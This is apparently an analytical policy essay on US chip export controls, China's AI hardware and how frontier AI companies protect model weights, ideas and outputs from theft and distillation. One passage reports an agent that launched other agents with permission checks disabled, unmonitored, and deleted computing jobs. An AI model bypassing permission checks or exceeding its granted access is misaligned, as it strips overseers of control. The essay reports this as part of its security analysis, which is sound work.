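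DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei chips is the clearest case of a delay caused by hardware. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next model to Huawei's chips. Part of the problem was Huawei's software, CANN, which is years behind Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. DeepSeek would have had much less reason to try Huawei's chips if it had had unrestricted access to Nvidia's.

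Huawei's chips have since become more useful. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for these chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training. Liang told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

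The delivery company Meituan went further. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, tested whether this was plausible. LongCat uses only about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. By a standard approximation, the training took:

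6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out Huawei's newest models and suggests something like the older Ascend 910B. Cunningham assumed that the chips reached 30% of their theoretical speed, as Huawei had reported for another large training run, and allowed for breakdowns. He estimated that 50,000 chips would then need about 33 days to train LongCat. He judged Meituan's claim feasible, although the company did not publish how long the run took or how often chips failed. LongCat shows that Chinese chips can train a very large model, but it performs well below the leading models, so it is not evidence that they can train one of the best.

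Cunningham then estimated how long it would take to train Moonshot's Kimi K3, a stronger model than LongCat. Kimi K3 needed slightly more than twice as much training compute as LongCat, if Moonshot used a similar amount of data. Training it on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could theoretically finish in about five days.

That difference of about six weeks covers only the final run, which may use a fifth or less of the whole project's compute. Developers also have to test designs and data on smaller models and train the finished base model further. At the same speed, five times the work would occupy the Ascend cluster for about eight months. The true figure may be lower, because much of the later work is running a model rather than training it. Cunningham estimates that matching a GB300 takes eight to ten Huawei chips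 for training but only about three to five for running a model. Chinese developers can also shorten the work by adding more chips, if they can get them. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia hardware for the most important training runs, which fits these estimates.

Better methods weaken the link between compute and performance. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, according to estimates collected by Barnett. Suppose that two developers use the same methods, but one has only 1/k of the other's compute. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, the poorer developer reaches the same level after:

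delay in years = log k / log r

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by about 25 months at the slowest rate (r = 3), 12 months at r = 10 and 7 months at the fastest (r = 60). Chinese models lagged by three to eight months in 2026, near or below the bottom of this range, so something must be offsetting the shortage. American companies spread their compute over hundreds of millions of users and many projects, so a Chinese developer's disadvantage on any one model may be less than tenfold. Chinese developers also learn from published research and from distillation.

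### The case that controls backfire

Critics of the controls accept that they hurt Chinese developers at first, but expect them to build up Chinese competitors in the long run. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, were set to dominate China's AI server market. Nvidia still had 55% of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Without the controls, much of that money would probably have gone to Nvidia.

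Export controls give Huawei experience as well as money. Much of Nvidia's lead in software comes from working with developers who push its chips to their limits and report what goes wrong, and the controls make Chinese developers do the same for Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay far behind until at least 2030, but accepts that this feedback could improve Huawei's software faster than the company's published specifications suggest. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the November rule to add to Beijing's incentive to develop its own chips.

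A shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to be more efficient. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy* argues that Washington has concentrated on defence while Chinese companies have got round its barriers, developed cheaper models and sought a dominant position in open-source AI. LongCat's designers, for example, moved part of the work from calculation to memory look-ups and divided the training among the chips in six different ways. They did this partly to make up for weaker hardware, and a company with plenty of Nvidia chips might not have done the same.

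American companies bear some of the cost of chip controls. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the second quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, and its H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Nvidia could afford the loss because its data-centre computing revenue was still 50% higher than a year earlier. Losing China's developers permanently could cost it much more.

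The controls may also have come too late, because announcing restrictions years before enforcing them gives Chinese companies time to prepare. Chinese companies bought H800s for a year before BIS closed that gap, and they stockpiled foreign memory before the HBM controls took effect. Huawei used TSMC-made processors in many of its 2025 chips. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad freely until November 2026. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

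These arguments are stronger for the future than for the present. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and customers are waiting for Huawei's chips, so production, rather than demand, now limits Huawei's sales. More customers can't raise its output much until its suppliers get better machines and more memory, which other American controls restrict. The extra revenue could pay for expansion later, but Beijing had been pursuing self-reliance in chips for years, and its decision to hold back the H200s suggests it would have supported Huawei anyway.

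Efficient methods also spread outside China. When a Chinese developer publishes a way to train a model with half the compute, American companies can use it on far more chips. That reduces the advantage the Chinese developer gains from inventing the method, though it doesn't help American companies that lose customers to cheap open-weight models.

Critics are right that the export controls have had gaps, but those gaps don't show that strict controls would fail. Critics expect Chinese companies to find new gaps, while supporters expect the US government to close the old ones. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, but that claim was premature because Huawei was producing less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

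### Nvidia against Anthropic

Jensen Huang was long one of the most vocal advocates in Washington for selling chips to China. His main argument is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also build on its software, which keeps them dependent on an American company. He argues that if Washington stops the sales, Huawei will get the customers and the revenue, and other countries will eventually build on its standard.

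Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants tighter controls. The company makes its case with two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington tightens controls on compute, disrupts distillation and speeds up the adoption of AI, which gives democracies a commanding lead. In the other, Washington loosens the controls or fails to build on its lead, and China competes near the frontier. Anthropic stresses that the chance to secure the lead may not last.

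Amodei and Huang disagree partly about what an additional Nvidia chip in China would replace. If it replaced a Huawei chip, the sale would reduce Huawei's revenue and leave Chinese developers with about as much compute as before. But as long as Huawei sells every chip it can make, an H200 adds to China's total compute. The evidence in late 2026 favours Amodei on that point. Huang's argument will become stronger if Chinese memory production grows as planned and Huawei has chips to spare, though Epoch AI projects that weak chip performance would then replace memory as Huawei's main limit.

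Huang and Amodei also disagree about how much the next few years matter. A lead of several months matters far more if AI soon starts to speed up its own development than if progress continues at an ordinary pace for decades. In the second case, a lasting hold on the world's AI hardware market may matter more than a short lead. Counting chips can't settle this disagreement. Each man's position also fits his own company's interests.

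### What would have happened without controls

The lag between American and Chinese models can't by itself show the effect of the controls, although people often cite it as evidence for or against them. Observers can see how far China lags with the controls in place, but they have to guess how far it would lag without them. The table shows three possibilities for an observed lag of five months.

| Lag without controls | Lag with controls | Effect of the controls |
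|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 months | Four months of delay |
| 5 months | 5 months | None |
| 7 months | 5 months | Two months of help, by forcing efficiency and investment |

The numbers are invented, but the benchmark results are consistent with each of them. A steady lag over several years also provides little evidence of whether the controls slow Chinese developers. The lag could be steady because chips don't matter much, or because smuggling, chip rental and improvements in methods grew fast enough to offset tighter rules.

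*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, by the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, argues that Chinese developers would lag by a consistent few months if they distilled each new American model and then released their own. It suggests that without distillation, the American lead might be far longer than seven months. On this view, which Anthropic shares, the controls work and distillation hides their effect. But developers who learned from published papers and former employees could also show a consistent lag.

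Statistical work has so far been better at measuring how strict the rules are than what they achieve. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimated growth trends for Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and compared the chips that export rules restrict with those they let through. The policy change that opened the way for the H200 cut the difference in performance from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. They also found that performance at 16 bits doubled every 1.43 years, so the two gaps can be expressed in time:

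1.43 × log₂(23.6) ≈ 6.5 years

1.43 × log₂(3.54) ≈ 2.6 years

In principle, China went from being able to buy chips six and a half years behind the best to being able to buy chips two and a half years behind. Beijing and Nvidia between them kept most of the new chips from arriving, so the change was not a useful test of whether more compute shortens Chinese AI developers' lag.

Rental prices would help show whether Chinese developers are short of chips or short of money. An hour on an H100 should cost much more in China than in countries without restrictions if the controls are what limits developers, and about the same if they can't afford more compute. Researchers would need prices from actual contracts, since advertised prices often leave out discounts.

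An internal list of the planned training runs that Moonshot or Tencent postponed or shrank for lack of chips would be better still, because it would show directly how a shortage affects models. The companies have little reason to publish one, but such information sometimes leaks, as it did from Liang's meeting.

The November rule offers the best chance of a proper comparison, because it affects some Chinese companies more than others. Economists could compare developers who rented much of their compute abroad with those who relied on data centres in China, before and after the rule:

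effect = (change at firms that rented abroad) − (change at other firms)

If the time between major models rose from five months to eight in the first group and from five to six in the second, the estimated effect would be two months. Subtracting the second group's increase from the first's removes changes that affect both groups equally, such as a breakthrough that everyone copies.

The comparison would still have problems. Only a handful of companies train leading models, so one failed project could change the result. Firms that lose their rented chips will also compete for compute inside China and slow the other firms down, which would make the rule look less effective than it is. Models released in early 2027 will have been trained mostly before the rule took effect, so the first useful evidence will probably come from models released in the second half of that year.

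## How well AI companies protect their secrets

Chip controls lose much of their value if a Chinese developer can steal a finished American model, because the thief benefits from the compute used to train it. The AI companies have to prevent such theft themselves, and their defences are much better suited to stopping criminals than intelligence services.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual standard for judging these defences. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. Their report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should stop.

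The table shows how large an operation each level should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of research ideas, also includes the budgets and staff numbers.

| Level | Attacker | Largest operation it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
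| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Approval by several people, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Leading state services in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
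| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A network with no connection to the outside world |

A leading cyber power can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind that calls for SL5. The protection a company needs against China therefore depends on how much Beijing wants its model. The $10 million cost of an SL4-type operation would hardly deter a state service, since it is about an eighth of the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

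In 2024 RAND found that frontier companies had not fully implemented several urgent security measures, such as reducing the number of people with access to model weights. It thought companies could implement most of these measures within about a year. SL5, the security level meant to withstand attacks by the strongest states, was "currently not possible", and some of the measures it requires might take five years to develop.

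The experts largely agreed about RAND's two lowest security levels and disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered the levels as guidance, not as a standard auditors could certify, so a company's claim to be "around SL3" is its own opinion.

### Where the companies stand in 2026

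In May 2025 Anthropic described its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, designed to protect model weights from non-state attackers. Its August 2026 risk report lists criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies as the attackers it aims to stop, according to a security blogger's account, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws. It said that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently resist these attackers.

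Anthropic's ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which should also stop insiders as senior as a member of the research team. The limits of ASL-3 matter for China in particular, because it covers attacks by a Chinese company that hires a hacker but may not cover attacks by one that gets help from the Ministry of State Security. Anthropic can't know in advance which it will face.

Anthropic listed ten controls on its model weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, a list of permitted programs and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. In the published list, Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of them and did not say which six. Outsiders therefore know which controls exist but not how well most of them work.

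Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace the few specialists able to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research, but Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level on its own. The company also promises "moonshot" research on resisting the world's best-resourced attackers, and a central log of critical development work that AI would search for suspicious behaviour by insiders.

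Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections, less careful competitors would lead development. This is a better argument against pausing development than against preventing theft, because stronger security at Anthropic protects Claude whatever OpenAI does. But a thief who fails to steal Claude might find an equally good model at a company with weaker security, and Anthropic's spending would then do little to keep the technology out of China.

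In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart roughly estimated that most frontier developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving into SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4. She cautioned that no company states this publicly. Her estimate doesn't distinguish between OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Google's failure to notice Linwei Ding's uploads and the hacking of OpenAI's internal messages date from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence of either company's security now.

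Mahmood (2026) told Congress in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that insiders believe state adversaries regularly steal frontier weights, citing a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. That report also described a joke among one developer's researchers that their employer should call itself "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all its work. These accounts don't establish that any theft took place. But the lack of a publicly confirmed theft isn't very reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public.

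Anthropic's incidents are better evidence of how security fails in practice. A few contractors at companies that label training data obtained a key to Anthropic's models and used some that were outside their assigned work. They could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this only through an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any model weights.

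AI agents also pose an insider risk. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources, and it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. ai.rud.is reports that none of them was under automated monitoring. Staff found out only because one agent deleted many computing jobs, apparently by mistake. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but it still doesn't monitor every employee's use of AI on its sensitive computers.

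### What protects the weights

A company can start by keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely watched systems, then limit who can access them. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was in the low tens, while others considered a limit that strict unnecessary or impractical. Software can reduce the conflict between security and research access by letting researchers run or adjust a model without being able to copy its weights.

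Two-person approval prevents anyone from opening the weights alone, which protects against a single disgruntled employee or an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. A hardware security key, a small device that the employee must have at hand to log in, makes a stolen password useless by itself.

Confidential computing is a feature of some processors that keeps data encrypted while a program uses it, so someone who gains control of the surrounding software still can't read a model's weights. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, although in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use with large models.

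Weights are also easier to protect than most secrets because the file is so large. A company can limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold it. The time a file takes to leave is:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / rate in bits per second

For a file of two terabytes, or 2 × 10¹² bytes, at one gigabit per second:

8 × 2 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

At one megabit per second:

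8 × 2 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 16,000,000 seconds ≈ 185 days

A thief could take the whole model overnight at the faster transfer rate, but would need six months at the slower one, giving the company that long to notice. The stolen model would also be six months old by then. If Chinese developers need six to nine months to match today's best American model by themselves, stealing it at the slower rate would save them three months at most.

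But a cap also limits the model's answers to customers. A 750-word answer takes up about 4,500 bytes, so a cap of one megabit per second allows about 28 such answers a second. A service with millions of users needs far more. A low cap therefore suits computers that store or train a model better than those that serve the public. This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about caps. Some thought companies could use them without much inconvenience, while others expected severe harm to legitimate use and little benefit.

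The same cap does nothing for ideas. The table assumes 2,000 characters of plain text per page and 200 for the sentence.

| What leaves | Size | At one gigabit per second | At one megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Text of 14,000 pages, as many as Ding copied | 28 megabytes | 0.2 seconds | 4 minutes |
| One sentence describing a training method | 200 bytes | Under a hundredth of a millisecond | 1.6 milliseconds |

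A cap on how much data can leave a company's network cannot protect a secret short enough to fit in a sentence. No company could work under a cap that low, and an employee can also memorize the secret and tell someone in person.

### What protects ideas

A sentence that reveals a new training method can be very valuable to a thief, who can apply the method to every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only one. The leading Chinese developers have the data and engineers to use such a method, even if they are short of chips.

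Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways ideas can leak. The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much in casual conversation or at a conference. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, careless configuration and former employees, because these leaks depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

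The main defence is to divide research knowledge into compartments so that no one person knows everything. At the second of the study's five levels, which match RAND's, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. At the third, the company formally classifies documents, keeps a list of who may enter each compartment, bans personal devices from AI research and watches for unusual behaviour on its network. These measures would have made Ding's copying harder, since he uploaded material about several systems to a personal account. But if a researcher inside a compartment decides to leak, the company can only limit how much that person knows.

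The fourth level is meant to defend against state attackers and affects employees' private lives. The company restricts foreign travel, requires staff to report relationships, reviews their publications and allows remote work only from approved places. It also makes them take holidays and rotate duties, because irregularities are often discovered while the usual person is away. At the fifth level, staff with access to the most sensitive ideas need a security clearance or something equivalent, can't work on those ideas remotely and might live on site.

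Most of the experts from the intelligence world thought soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping were essential against states, but some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. A company that thinks attackers want its weights more than its ideas may protect the weights at the fourth level and the ideas only at the second. That could be a mistake against China, because Chinese developers already have strong models and may gain more from knowing how to make the next one.

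### Defences against distillation

None of these measures prevents distillation, because distillers access the model the same way paying customers do. Providers have to decide whom to serve and how much of the model's output to reveal.

Identity checks target the false accounts used in most of the known campaigns. Anthropic also refuses customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. A Chinese developer's foreign subsidiary therefore can't buy access honestly. The ban also excludes companies with no interest in training models, such as a Chinese-owned shipping company in Singapore.

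A small error rate can block many legitimate users when distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detection system catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others:

distillers caught: 0.90 × 25,000 = 22,500

legitimate accounts flagged: 0.01 × 9,975,000 = 99,750

More than four in five of the flagged accounts would be legitimate. If the provider cut the error rate to 0.1%, the legitimate share would fall to about three in ten. These invented numbers illustrate why Toner expects many defences against distillation to create barriers to normal commercial use.

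Hiding a model's reasoning affects all customers a little instead of blocking some completely. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown summaries of its models' reasoning. Agents also often write short explanations between their actions, which are useful for training another model. With Fable 5, Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase these explanations when they are 50 to 500 tokens long.

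Anthropic tested these defences by training base models on transcripts from real use. The defences clearly reduced how much those models improved at coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. It counts distillation as successful only if someone collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and the model trained on them improves substantially at tasks Anthropic considers high-risk. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three Anthropic disclosed in February, involved 150,000 exchanges, about fifteen times that number. The defences also inconvenience customers, since a programmer who wants to know why an agent made a mistake sees only a paraphrase of its explanation.

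American security agencies suggested in their September advisory that providers secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. A blocked customer can complain or go elsewhere, but one who gets subtly wrong answers might use them in a product. Providers should therefore require much stronger evidence before altering answers than before asking for identification.

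Providers also need records of past requests to recognise a campaign. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, mainly to detect hacking and weapons development spread over many requests. The plan conflicts with its arrangements for customers who had paid for a service that stored nothing, such as those in regulated industries.

Providers can also share what they find. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) says the company passed information about hackers to the authorities and to industry partners where appropriate. Companies also exchange some information about distillation under a 2015 cybersecurity law, and Toner wants the Justice Department to resolve the antitrust doubts that discourage them from sharing more. More sharing would burden legitimate users much less than stricter screening, as long as companies exchange information about attackers'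 methods and don't circulate unchecked lists of suspects.

Better defences against distillation may also make theft of a model's weights more likely. As ordinary access becomes harder and reveals less, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison, a risk Anthropic acknowledged in its August report. A company that blocks distillers but doesn't improve the security of its weights could lose the weights themselves, which would be more serious than distillation.

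### Slower research

Researchers make progress partly by combining ideas from different projects, and compartments are meant to make this difficult. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their third security level to impose noticeable constraints, and the fourth and fifth to completely change how a company works. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that security teams at AI companies want better protection but try not to slow development.

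If new security rules slowed an American company's research by 10% for a year, it would lose about 1.2 months of progress. The rules would help preserve the American lead only if they prevented leaks that would have saved Chinese developers more time than that. Nobody has measured how much such rules slow research or how much time the leaks they prevent would save. But some measures, such as closing unused accounts and deleting extra copies of model weights, hardly slow anyone, so companies have little excuse for not taking them.

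### Foreign-born staff

Mahmood told Congress that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American laboratories and research institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China. He thinks most of them are probably Chinese nationals, and argues that they would have little choice if Beijing made demands, because Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. The risk is real, since Chinese officials can put pressure on someone whose parents live in China. But the law alone isn't evidence of how often researchers receive such demands or comply with them.

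An employer that excluded these researchers would lose a large part of the talent that the American lead depends on. Some would probably join Chinese competitors and take what they know with them. Excluding them would also treat thousands of people as suspects because of where they were born, and would do nothing about an American who sells secrets.

Toner wants companies to vet and monitor people with access to the most sensitive secrets, while protecting the contribution of foreign nationals. State employment laws may discourage such checks, and she suggests Congress consider removing these obstacles. Companies can base the checks on a person's access and conduct, which provided the warning signs in Ding's case, rather than on nationality.

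### Secrecy and public oversight

A company can use security as a reason to tell the public less. Anthropic withheld some weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version of its August report, partly so that future models would not be trained on them. The precaution is sensible, but readers have to trust the company's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Toner argues that the conflict is smaller than it looks. Governments and the public mostly need to know what models can do, what goals developers train them to pursue, why developers think their precautions are sufficient and how far AI has automated its own development. Almost none of this would help a competitor copy a training method. A company can share more sensitive information privately with the government, or let an independent auditor work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. For example, an outside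 evaluator from METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

Strict measures against leaks can also silence employees who want to report a danger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore include whistleblower protection at their second level, well before the levels that introduce close surveillance of staff. Toner supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act because existing laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what might worry an AI researcher is legal.

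### Government help and requirements

To reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, a company needs more than ordinary security products. RAND expects that it would need help from the national security agencies, which know more about how foreign intelligence services operate. Toner proposes that the government share more of this intelligence, process security clearances for AI company staff promptly and strengthen existing programmes at the NSA and CAISI. The SL5 Task Force is meanwhile trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt. Since secure buildings and staff clearances can take years, companies that may need them in 2030 would have to start soon.

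Voluntary help may not be enough, because a company pays the full cost of better security while the whole country shares the benefit. A foreign intelligence service needs to steal only one frontier model, so the American lead depends on the security of the least protected frontier company. A legal minimum would stop companies from gaining an advantage by spending less on security. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for large developers that would classify the theft of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident". In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI was free to decide that it did not need to report the hacking of its internal messages to the FBI.

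A minimum security standard should apply only to companies whose models are worth a state's effort to steal, because large developers can afford such rules more easily than small ones. Legislators would also have to choose which security level to require. Companies that have finished SL2 could probably reach SL3 within a year or two, and it would protect against most criminals and many insiders, but it would not reliably stop Chinese intelligence. SL4 would come closer to doing so, but if the law required it before companies had built the necessary hardware and facilities, they would mostly claim compliance that no outsider could check.
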